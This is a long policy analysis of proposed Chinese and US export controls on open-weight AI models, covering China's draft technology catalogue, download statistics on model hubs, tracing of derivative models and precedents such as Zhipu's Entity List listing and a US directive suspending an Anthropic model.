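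The TikTok precedent shows that China will use the catalogue this way and that a large company will obey. It is a weaker guide to open models, because TikTok's algorithm was secret and Beijing could keep controlling it for years, whereas the ministry can control an open model only before the first upload.

Even before the October draft, lawyers thought Chinese officials were reading the existing rules broadly. In April, 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI 企业出海（三）*, a law firm's guide for AI companies expanding abroad, that regulators were considering whether a technology had in substance left the country, not just whether its ownership had formally changed. They also point out that China has a second system, under its Export Control Law, for items with both civilian and military uses. The two systems overlap only in part, so a model that clears the catalogue might still need permission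 under the Export Control Law.

### What the draft covers

The draft adds 40 AI, biotechnology and solar power technologies to the catalogue. The 23 in AI concern large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), computing clusters and information processing. Of the 40, 14 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list.

China's commerce ministry counts moving a restricted technology from inside China to outside as an export, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. By that test, foreigners can freely use a model through the lab's website, app or API (which lets one program send requests to another), because the weights stay on the lab's servers, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export.

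The ministry also leaves out lightweight models that run on the user's device. This exclusion fits the test poorly, because the weights do end up abroad. Officials may think a model small enough for a phone isn't worth guarding.

For now, only the registration is binding. China's Ministry of Commerce requires a company to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there. A company must also register if the owner or controller of the technology is about to become a foreign party. The ministry can add other cases by notice, and the requirement covers exports that were under way but unfinished on 16 October.

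The Manus case probably influenced the rule on changes of control. The maker of Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy the company for $2 billion or more. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that the deal was off. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (the title begins, roughly, "No getting away now"), credits the case with pushing Beijing towards formal controls. A lab that hoped to avoid the new rules by moving to Singapore would first have to get its technology out of China, and that move might itself require registration.

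The registration form fits a sale much better than an open release. It has fields for the recipient, the destination country, the purpose and the expected value of the export. If the Beijing lab publishes a successor, Meiyu 2, anyone in any country can be the recipient, and the price is zero. Open releases presumably still need registering because an open-source licence, such as the MIT licence DeepSeek uses, lets people abroad use the model.

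Only the exporter has to register. Hugging Face has no duty to check whether a Chinese lab has registered, and the announcement doesn't require foreign hosts to remove anything.

### Which models are big enough

The announcement's size limits are in an annex rather than the main text, and press reports of them vary. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business news site Caixin, says that models with more than 2 trillion parameters would be restricted. 荣 gives three tests, any one of which would be enough: at least 2 trillion parameters, at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The headline of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) supports the ranking test. The computing figure has the weakest support because only 荣 gives it, but it is plausible,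 since the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule used the same number.

The tests catch quite different models. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program corrects it.

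Meiyu uses all 70 billion of its parameters on every token. If the lab trained it on 15 trillion tokens, training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. Meiyu also has far fewer than 2 trillion parameters. It would therefore be restricted only if it ranked in the top ten, which is unlikely for a model of that size, or if the lab had trained it on sensitive data.

Suppose that Meiyu 2 has 2.5 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. Training it on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, which is less than 1.5 times as many as Meiyu took and under a tenth of the computing threshold. Meiyu 2 is still restricted because of its parameter count. Models built this way reach the parameter limit long before the computing limit.

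荣 puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies through its ranking. A lab could avoid the parameter threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion. The ranking is harder to plan for because it depends on what competitors release. An unpublished model also has no public ranking, so someone would have to decide from private tests whether it belongs in the top ten.

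The rule on training data applies to models of any size. Chinese law defines "important data" as data that could harm national security or the economy if leaked, and has a stricter category called "core data". *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster, explains that a model offered as a service after training on important data would be restricted, and that one trained on core data could not be exported at all. A small hospital model might therefore fall under the rule while a much larger general chatbot did not.

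China could also restrict models on cybersecurity grounds. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Models that are good at programming are usually fairly good at finding vulnerabilities too. If officials applied these entries to general-purpose models, they could restrict a model even if it passed every size test. Zhipu had already made the weights of GLM-5.3 public when the article appeared, so the controls would come too late to prevent that release.

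### How automatic is an automatic licence?

The ministry promises to treat open releases leniently. Meiyu and its copies are outside the controls because they are already public. Future releases of restricted models would get "automatic licences" and similar measures to make exporting easier. The spokesperson said such exports could basically go ahead as soon as the exporter reported them.

An ordinary licence is much slower. Under China's regulations on technology trade, officials have 30 working days to decide on an application. If they approve it, the exporter can negotiate a contract, and then has to apply again for the licence itself. A lab that had to do this for every version would struggle to keep up with competitors that release new models every few weeks.

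玉渊谭天 wrote to rebut a rumour in the markets and foreign policy circles that China was about to block AI exports. Its main evidence was that, within about a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews overstates the result by calling it an "approval". Companies register under the interim system, and none has yet had to apply for a licence under the new entries.

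The two registrations suggest that the paperwork is quick when officials have no objection, but they don't show what happens when officials object. 玉渊谭天 doesn't name the models or their sizes, and it had good reason to publicise easy cases. Lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told the account that they were still waiting for clearer operating instructions.

Beijing may also have considered going further. In July 2026, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The talks covered models the companies had not yet released, according to a later Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Also in July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) described Beijing as weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

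The October draft does not restrict online services, so it is milder than a limit on overseas access would have been. Companies may have helped soften it. 玉渊谭天 says that work on the draft began in the first half of the year, and that the technical criteria for some AI entries changed over several months as the industry developed. The lawyers said the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. This could mean that Beijing listens to its labs, or that it can change the criteria again when it wants to. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of the ministry's answers, supports both readings. The ministry says it will adjust the list as technology develops and remove technologies that are no longer advanced, which would suit a policy of releasing older models while holding back the newest ones.

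Nearly all open releases will most likely go ahead with a few days' notice to the ministry. But even an automatic licence requires an application, whereas before October a lab could upload its files without one. The change gives officials advance warning of each restricted model and a chance to call the lab. If they ever block a release, it will probably be one of the strongest models, which foreign users would miss most.

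Labs may also withhold their weights without being refused permission to export them. A lab in Beijing is even less willing than a US hub to test an unclear rule. It can instead offer Meiyu 2 only through its own API, which requires no export licence and lets it charge for every request. The draft doesn't forbid open release, but it makes withholding the weights slightly easier than before.

### Which uses would survive if both sides tightened

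The Chinese rules are least strict about API access, which MOFCOM prefers because it keeps the technology in China. Many US companies like this kind of access least, and run the weights themselves to keep their data away from the lab.

Chinese labs could offer American customers a compromise by running their models on their own servers outside China. Under the draft, installing a restricted model abroad requires a licence, but the licence can be automatic if the risk is fairly controllable, for example when the model runs on the company's own overseas cloud. This might satisfy a customer who worries only about where the data is stored, but it would not satisfy a US official, because a company under Chinese jurisdiction would still be handling the data.

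The table shows what would be left if both governments took steps they have not taken. In this scenario, Beijing starts refusing licences for China's strongest models, and Washington uses its powers over foreign technology to issue a broad order covering Chinese online services and the hosting and use of Chinese weights.

| Way of using a Chinese model | China's draft | Where the user's data goes | If both sides tightened |
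|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's website, app or API, run from China | Outside the controls | To the lab, in China | Closed to Americans; open to everyone else |
| The lab's own servers abroad | Licence if restricted, possibly automatic | To the lab, outside China | Closed to Americans; elsewhere, only with Beijing's permission |
| Newly published weights on the user's servers | Automatic licence if restricted | Stays with the user | The strongest models never come out; Americans may not use the others |
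| Weights published earlier | Outside the controls | Stays with the user | Open outside the US; inside it, only to people who defy the order |
| Unpublished weights licensed to one customer | Licence if restricted | Stays with the customer | Closed to Americans; case by case elsewhere |
| A small model on a phone or laptop | Outside the controls | Can stay on the device | Closed to Americans; open to everyone else |

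Americans would lose nearly all lawful access to Chinese models. Users elsewhere would keep the online services and the older weights. A bank in Jakarta could no longer get both a current model and control of its data from a Chinese lab, even though no Indonesian rule had changed. It would have to send its data to the lab, use an older model or buy from another country.

If only Washington tightened its export controls, the bank could still get new weights through ModelScope or a mirror. If only Beijing did, the US retailer could lawfully keep running Meiyu for years, but it would have no Meiyu 2 to upgrade to. This loss would be less disruptive for the retailer because nothing would stop working on a particular day.

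Beijing might also treat some countries better than others. The draft promises extra help with technology exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed, even though 玉渊谭天 contrasts China's approach with American rules that sort countries by how much Washington trusts them. This help could matter for private licences, or for installing models on servers in a member country. It would matter little for open releases, because people in non-member countries can also download the files once they are public.

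### Fewer chips, fewer weights

The United States can also reduce the supply of new Chinese models by restricting access to chips rather than the models themselves. Training Meiyu 2 takes thousands of advanced chips, and US rules have long limited which chips Chinese companies can buy. One way around these limits was to rent chips abroad. An engineer in Beijing can log in to a data centre in Malaysia and use chips that nobody could legally ship to China. The US rule of 16 November 2026 restricts this kind of remote access.

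A lab that loses rented chips can still train the same model, but more slowly. Suppose it planned a three-month run on 20,000 chips, half of them rented in Malaysia. Without the rented half, the run would take about six months, or the lab would have to train a smaller model. It might also have to choose between training Meiyu 2 and serving its existing customers, because both need chips.

Two of the most anticipated Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4, are reportedly delayed. The November rule probably doesn't fully explain the delays, because large training runs take months and the rule was less than three weeks old in early December. It could have interrupted a run on rented chips, but the shortage began in the summer, before the rule existed. Labs also miss their dates for ordinary reasons, such as a training run that goes wrong or a competitor's release that makes the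 new model look weak.

How much the rule slows Chinese labs from now on depends on enforcement. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note from 2 December, says Washington could bargain with Beijing over technology controls or robustly enforce the limits on chips and computing, but that a middle path is more likely than either. Under a middle path, Chinese labs would probably release somewhat fewer models, and release them later.

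The chip rule may also make it easier for Beijing to apply its export controls. MOFCOM's test is whether technology moves from inside China to outside, and weights that a lab trains in Malaysia are outside China from the start. The lab could argue that releasing them is not an export, though it would not escape the controls entirely, because its methods and code may still have crossed the border. If the rule forces the lab to move its training back to China, the weights start on servers there and every foreign release is clearly an export.

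If Meiyu 2 is released late, or only as an API, a US hub has nothing to take down and its lawyers have nothing to review. This makes the hub's figures harder to interpret, because a drop in new Chinese uploads could result from caution among hosts in New York, export registration by a ministry in Beijing or a chip shortage in Malaysia.

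## What measurements of model hubs show

Telling those causes apart would take a good record of what the hub held beforehand, who downloaded it and what people had built on it. Parts of that record exist for Hugging Face because anyone can collect them. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes a crawl of the hub on 28 February 2026 that found 2,669,509 public models. Comparing crawls from before and after a US order would show which pages had gone, but not how many people had relied on them, which is much harder to estimate.

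### The Chinese share of downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* has the best data, Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of its authors work at the company. The paper counts at most one download per user per day and leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Most of its comparisons also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps loading old models that hardly anyone uses.

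On that basis, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8 percent. Both figures look low because the study credits each download to whoever uploaded the files. More than half of the downloads were credited to individual users with no known affiliation or to international and online groups. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 percent, more than all American developers combined. It repackages other developers' models, so when it compresses a DeepSeek model, downloads of the compressed version don't count as Chinese. Downloads of the German hobbyist's version of Meiyu wouldn't count as Chinese either.

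Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, leave these uploaders out and follow about 1,500 language models from well-known companies and institutes. By March 2026 they had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the public dashboard for *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found a Chinese share of over 45 percent for recently uploaded models. The 41 percent that Just Security quotes comes from Hugging Face (2026), which doesn't explain how it treats uploaders without a country.

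| Source | What it counts | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Models created August 2024 to August 2025, credited to the uploader | 17% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads in the year to March 2026 | 41% |
| Praas and colleagues | Downloads in 2025 of models up to a year old | Over 45% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models from named organisations, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |

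An order that covered only the Chinese labs' own pages would affect a share probably best estimated by the 17 percent figure. An order that also covered derivatives would affect a much larger share, because many of the individuals and online groups repackage Chinese models. Nobody has published a figure for that share.

Raw download counts are larger still, and less reliable. According to *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), Hugging Face reported more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months of 2026. Lambert and Brand had counted 942 million over more than two years. Some of the difference is growth, but Lambert and Brand also excluded several kinds of model and filtered unexplained spikes out of the earlier data. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, mentions spikes of more than 10 million downloads for a single small Qwen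 model.

Most downloads are of very small models. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion for 1 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer figures. The 2-trillion-parameter limit in China's draft would have affected at most 1 percent of those downloads. The limit would still matter, because few people can run a model that large themselves and most use it through an inference provider.

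### What a download count misses

Suppose the US retailer's engineers test their shop assistant 50 times a day, and each test downloads Meiyu again. Hugging Face's ordinary counter, which records every request for the files, would add 18,250 downloads in a year. With repeat downloads removed, the total would be 365, or one per day. Suppose also that a bank in Jakarta downloads Meiyu once, copies it to its own servers and gives it to 20,000 employees. Both methods would count the bank as one download.

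Inference providers' use of models is as hard to measure from hub data as the bank's. Lambert and Brand therefore also use figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many providers. Among the most used open models there, the Chinese share of the text processed rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months. A model from the phone maker Xiaomi went from nothing to 27 percent within about a month of its release, with no matching rise in downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects OpenRouter as a measure because its customers are a limited group and tend to use it for models they can't easily get elsewhere. The OpenRouter figures do seem to show that a model can be heavily used and leave almost no trace on the hub, but they're probably a poor guide to how common this is.

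The public figures also don't include downloaders' locations. A reader of Interconnects asked how many American programmers were downloading Chinese models, and was told that Hugging Face doesn't offer downloads by region. The company presumably has some idea, since it reports that people tend to use models from their own part of the world, but outsiders can't work out how many of the people cut off by a US order would be Americans.

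Researchers filter out automated downloads because they can make a model look more widely used than it is. vLLM, a popular program for running models, used to download an old Meta model for its automatic tests, although hardly anyone used that model for anything else. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) gives a more extreme case, a small model for comparing sentences that had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. But a prediction of what a takedown would break should include automated downloads, because each one comes from a program that would stop with an error. The small Qwen models therefore matter more to such a prediction than their number of human users would suggest.

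A takedown would also make the record of downloads less complete. *Economies of Open Intelligence* includes only models that were still public at the time of data collection. If the hub deleted Meiyu, a later study using the same method would omit Meiyu's past downloads.

### Families of models

People who upload a derivative can use a tag to name its parent and identify it as a fine-tune, an adapter, a compressed copy or a merge, which combines the weights of two or more models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face.

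Of the 191,072 links found between a parent and a fine-tune, 40,922 had a parent that was itself a fine-tune, so about a fifth of the fine-tunes were at least two steps from the original model. Some families go much deeper. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 declared descendants, only 18 of them made directly from IBM's release. If Meiyu's family had the same structure, an order covering only direct derivatives would miss 128 of the 146.

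The records also get worse further down the tree of derivatives. On average, a derivative's description is about half as long as its parent's. In 15 percent of the parent-derivative pairs where both models state a licence, the licences differ. The derivative's licence is often less restrictive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Uploaders who ignore licence terms may also take little care over export rules.

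The share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 69 percent of new derivatives that month. For people who build on open models, an order against Qwen would therefore matter almost as much as an order against every Chinese lab. An order against DeepSeek would matter much less, although DeepSeek gets far more attention in Washington. These figures exclude most compressed copies and any derivative with five downloads or fewer.

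Estimates of how many Qwen derivatives exist vary a lot:

- Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, said over 100,000 in March.
- Hugging Face said over 113,000 in the same month, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged "Qwen".
- By the end of July the count was 151,448, growing by 180 to 210 a day, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes.
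- 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) gives over 170,000 by the end of November, which fits that rate.
- The Qwen team claimed over 300,000 in August, according to Zhang.

The two March figures from Hugging Face matter most for a legal rule because they differ by about 87,000 pages. How the rule treats those pages would depend on whether a tag is enough to make a model a derivative.

Many of these derivatives belong to people outside China. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) describes a Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models that accounts in South Korea published between January and August. Chinese models were the base for 49.3 percent of them, up from 1.2 percent in 2023. Ma writes for a Chinese state newspaper, which has an interest in promoting this result, but the study is Korean and its figures are specific. If Hugging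 Face removed all derivatives of Chinese models, about 910 of these Korean models would be taken down. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Southeast Asia's main regional models use both US and Chinese bases, partly to avoid depending on either country.

American companies would lose model pages too. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports that most open models above 100 billion parameters that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models. Nvidia and AMD had converted many of them to suit their own chips.

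### What people could download instead

How easily users could switch to another country's models probably depends on size. Lambert and Brand compare models of similar size with what they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = *D* / *C*

Here *D* is a model's total downloads a given number of days after release, and *C* is the total for the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. Six months after release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a *D*/*C* ratio of about 20. Someone who lost access to a Chinese model of around 100 billion parameters would have an obvious American replacement to try.

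Users had less choice among models above 250 billion parameters. In May 2026, eight of the ten most downloaded models of that size were Chinese, and the other two were versions of a Llama model from 2024. Nvidia and the US startup Thinking Machines have since released models of 561 billion and 952 billion parameters. Download figures can't show whether users of Chinese models would accept these new models instead, because people made their choices while the Chinese models were available.

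### When a base model disappears

If the US hub deletes only the Beijing lab's page for Meiyu, the effect on each derivative depends on whether it contains a full set of weights.

An adapter for Meiyu fails to load if the hub no longer provides Meiyu, because the program that loads the adapter reads the base model's name from a settings file and tries to download that model from the hub. People who already have Meiyu on disk can keep using the adapter, and those who find Meiyu on another site can usually change the name in the settings file in a minute.

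Compressed copies, full fine-tunes and merges contain all the weights they need, so they generally keep working. But some models also need a small code file, and a derivative's settings may point to that file on the original page instead of including a copy.

Other software fetches Meiyu by name. If Meiyu were taken down in September, the retailer's existing servers would keep working at first because the model is already in their memory, and nobody at the company would notice. But if the retailer added ten servers before Christmas and each tried to download Meiyu when it started, all ten would fail.

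The table uses invented numbers to show how many of 1,000 derivatives of Meiyu would work for a newcomer who has no copy of the base model. It assumes that every adapter names its parent, because the settings file requires it, and that a fifth of the people who upload other kinds of derivatives don't name the parent.

| Type of derivative | Number | Work after the hub removes only the base | Work after the hub also removes declared derivatives |
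|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copies | 400 | 400 | 80 |
| Adapters | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Full fine-tunes | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Merges | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 130 |

Removing only the base model does little to keep Meiyu from the public, because 400 compressed copies of it or its fine-tunes are still on the same site. The removal mainly hurts the people who made adapters. Even if the hub also found and removed every derivative, copies on other sites and private disks would still work.

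Most of the compressed copies were also published by people outside the original lab. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face had 28,531 Qwen models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on home computers, and Alibaba's Qwen account had published 54 of them. If that account were removed, the other 28,477 would remain until the hub removed them too.

Hugging Face says that interest in a new open model peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average. An order that took three months to draft would arrive after most people who wanted Meiyu had downloaded it.

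### Detecting a model's ancestry

The 130 undeclared derivatives are a problem for any rule that covers "derivative models", as the Senate's defence bill may. To find them, the hub would have to examine the models themselves.

A platform that has the weights of two models can compare them to check whether the models are related. Training starts from random numbers, so models with different starting numbers should not closely resemble each other in their details. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues developed a statistical test based on this idea and ran it on all 210 pairs of 21 open models. The test correctly identified every related pair, and it still worked when one model had been through a lot of further training.

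Other methods need only the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same prompts and checks whether they choose the same next word more often than models known to be unrelated. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the actual derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the derivatives it identified were real. The largest model tested had about 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to a model of Meiyu's size.

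If the study's detection rates did carry over, the test would find between 104 and 117 of the 130 undeclared derivatives. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If the test wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 unrelated models, a hub with 3 million models would have about 3,000 false alarms, and almost 97 percent of the flagged models would be unrelated to Meiyu. The test looks much better in the study because a far larger share of the models there were related.

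The hub could reduce false alarms by checking only models with the same internal layout as Meiyu. It could also concentrate on popular pages, since 华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5 percent of Hugging Face's models, or about 44,000, account for 99.2 percent of downloads. Someone would still have to review the flagged models, and uploaders would dispute the findings. In July 2025 an anonymous group published a comparison of weights that it said showed Huawei had built one of its Pangu models from Qwen, which Huawei denied. A US hub enforcing a rule on derivatives would regularly have to settle similar disputes, and for most pages it would be less work to delete the model before investigating.

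Distilled models are even harder to trace, because comparing weights doesn't work on them. Comparing answers might reveal a resemblance, but two models can also answer alike because they were trained on the same public text.

### Hugging Face and ModelScope

The supply of open models is already split at China's border. Since 2023, people in mainland China have generally been unable to open Hugging Face without a tool to bypass the government's internet filters. Many use ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in 2022, and others use mirrors of Hugging Face such as the volunteer-run hf-mirror.com. Changing one setting makes Hugging Face's own download software use that mirror.

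Chinese labs publish on both American and Chinese platforms. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* notes that Alibaba updates Qwen frequently on Hugging Face and on ModelScope. But ModelScope's catalogue is much smaller. In mid-2025 Alibaba put it at more than 70,000 models, when Hugging Face had nearly 1.9 million. The famous models are mostly on both, so most of the difference must be derivatives and small projects that people uploaded only to Hugging Face. A German user who moved to ModelScope after a US takedown would find Meiyu there, but perhaps not the adapter they relied on.

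China's block of Hugging Face is the closest thing to a natural experiment on fragmentation, and it caused less fragmentation than one might expect. Chinese models became the most downloaded on the site while most people in China could not open it. The block mainly kept Chinese users from downloading models, and Chinese labs found ways to keep uploading them. A US order would stop those uploads, and the Chinese case provides no evidence of what would happen then.

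What happened next would also be hard to measure, because none of the four download shares in the first table includes ModelScope. If a lab left Hugging Face and all its users followed it to ModelScope, all four would show the move as a collapse in use.

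## What happened when AI models were restricted or withdrawn

Some hosts and users have already dealt with restricted or withdrawn models. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two closed models. Several companies have also deleted their own open models from Hugging Face. These cases are the closest precedents for a ban on Chinese open models, though such a ban would differ from all of them.

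### A listed company's models on American servers

On 16 January 2025 BIS added ten companies in the Zhipu group to the Entity List because, according to the Federal Register notice (2025), their AI research advances China's military modernisation. Officials review applications for licences to supply these companies with a presumption of denial. Zhipu responded that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*.

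Hugging Face kept Zhipu's GLM models at that point and continued to add new ones, though a very cautious US host might have dropped them or at least declined new ones. Its data record for *GLM-5.3*, last modified in September 2026, shows the model as neither disabled nor gated, so anyone can download it without asking permission. The record lists the files' location as the United States and shows 442,064 downloads, a count that normally covers the previous 30 days.

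Cloud companies have gone further than the hub, because they run GLM on their own servers and charge for it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out access to AI models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced six additions on 10 February. All six came from Chinese labs, and two were Zhipu's GLM 4.7 and a smaller version of it. GLM 5 followed in March, according to AWS's *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS's list of Zhipu models, *Z.AI*, now also includes GLM 5.3.

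*Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026) announced on 16 June that the model was available on Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of servers for websites. The weights reached Hugging Face the same day, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview*. Either Cloudflare's engineers worked very fast or Zhipu gave them the files early. The listing allows Zhipu to share files in this way.

| US company | GLM models it has offered in 2026 | What it does with them |
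|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | GLM-5.3, among others | Stores and distributes the weights |
| AWS | GLM 4.7, 4.7 Flash, 5 and 5.3 | Runs them for customers |
| Cloudflare | GLM-5.2 and 5.3 | Runs them for customers |
| NVIDIA | GLM-5.2 | Packages the weights for its own chips |
| Together AI | GLM-5.2 | Runs it for customers |
| Fireworks AI | GLM-5.2 | Runs it for customers |

The full list is probably longer, because the price tracker CloudPrice also lists GLM-5.2 at Microsoft's Azure (through Fireworks), Google's Vertex AI and the data company Databricks. A price tracker is weaker evidence than a provider's own page, but the entries are unlikely to be made up, since these are three of the largest companies in the business.

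No US host appears to have publicly refused GLM because of the listing, but a company could have refused quietly by never adding the models and giving no reason. AWS may have done this for a while. It had offered a DeepSeek model since March 2025, and in December 2025 it added models from Moonshot and MiniMax, neither of which was on the Entity List, but nothing from Zhipu. It added GLM two months later. Its lawyers may have held GLM back until then, or AWS may equally have been waiting for a GLM model that its customers wanted.

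The additions are better evidence of what hosts think than old pages, which a hub can leave up through neglect. AWS had to install, price and announce GLM 4.7 more than a year after the listing. AWS's *GLM 5* also commits the company to keeping that model available until at least 11 February 2027. This is probably a standard term that a government order would override, but a company that expected to remove the model soon would have had reason to omit the commitment.

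NVIDIA needs BIS licences for its chip sales to China, yet its own catalogue names Zhipu AI as the developer of GLM-5.2 and gives the model's deployment geography as "Global". NVIDIA evidently doesn't think that distributing published weights from a company on the Entity List puts its chip licences at risk.

The listing has hurt Zhipu as BIS intended, by restricting what it can buy, though the company can still publish freely on American hubs. Tom's Hardware reports that the listing cut Zhipu off from Nvidia's H100 chips. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of GLM-5.5 to the new limits on foreign data centres and to OpenAI and Anthropic making it harder to train on their models' answers.

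This case shows only how hosts respond to an ordinary Entity List entry, which doesn't forbid hosting. Hosts seem to have read the law correctly and kept the lab's models available, so apparently not every listing would scare them into removing a lab's models. Blocking sanctions would forbid much more, and hosts have not yet faced them over an open model.

About five weeks after the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions over copied models, Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3, according to a Reuters report relayed in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Moonshot, which denies copying, wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue. Blocking sanctions would forbid such payments, but an Entity List entry alone would not. The talks were at an early stage and required little commitment,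 but the Treasury's public threat had not kept the cloud companies from taking part.

### When the lab restricts the host

Zhipu now sets its own conditions for large US hosts. It released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone do almost anything with a model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence for GLM-5.3 adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model and give customers meaningful control over what goes into it. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve months, it must pass a security review by Zhipu before using the model commercially. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

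Amazon is far above that threshold. Since AWS offers GLM 5.3, it has presumably passed the review or agreed other terms. Unlike downloading the weights, such a review could involve sending technology to a listed company. If AWS had to show Zhipu unpublished details of how its servers work, it would probably need a licence, which officials refuse by default. AWS could avoid this by disclosing only what is already public, if Zhipu accepted that.

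Cloudflare's revenue is too small for the clause to apply. Hugging Face's is too, but NVIDIA's purchase would put it over the threshold because the clause counts affiliates' revenue. After the purchase, Hugging Face could still offer GLM-5.3 for download, since distributing files is not the same as selling access to a running model. But it might need Zhipu's permission before running GLM-5.3 for paying customers.

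### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company understood that officials had heard of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down, said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

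Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running. This fits the definition of over-compliance, but the company had little choice, because even a good nationality check would have left it at serious legal risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 4 million users who are foreign nationals, and its new nationality check wrongly lets through 1 percent of them. If the government counted each of those 40,000 people as one violation, at the 2025 maximum of $374,474, the penalties could reach about $15 billion. A government probably wouldn't demand that much from a company that was trying to comply, but the company's lawyers would still prefer to switch the model off until they had a better check.

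A model hub would be in a worse position, because people can download most open models without an account. If Commerce required licences for foreigners to receive Meiyu's weights, the hub could not distinguish an American in Ohio from a Canadian student next door. It could block foreign internet addresses, which would stop most users in Jakarta, but it could do little about foreign nationals inside the United States, whom the June directive expressly included. The Anthropic case suggests that a hub under a strict order, with no way to check nationality, would take the model's page down for everyone.

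The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. A large company could build them for its paying customers much more easily than a free download site could.

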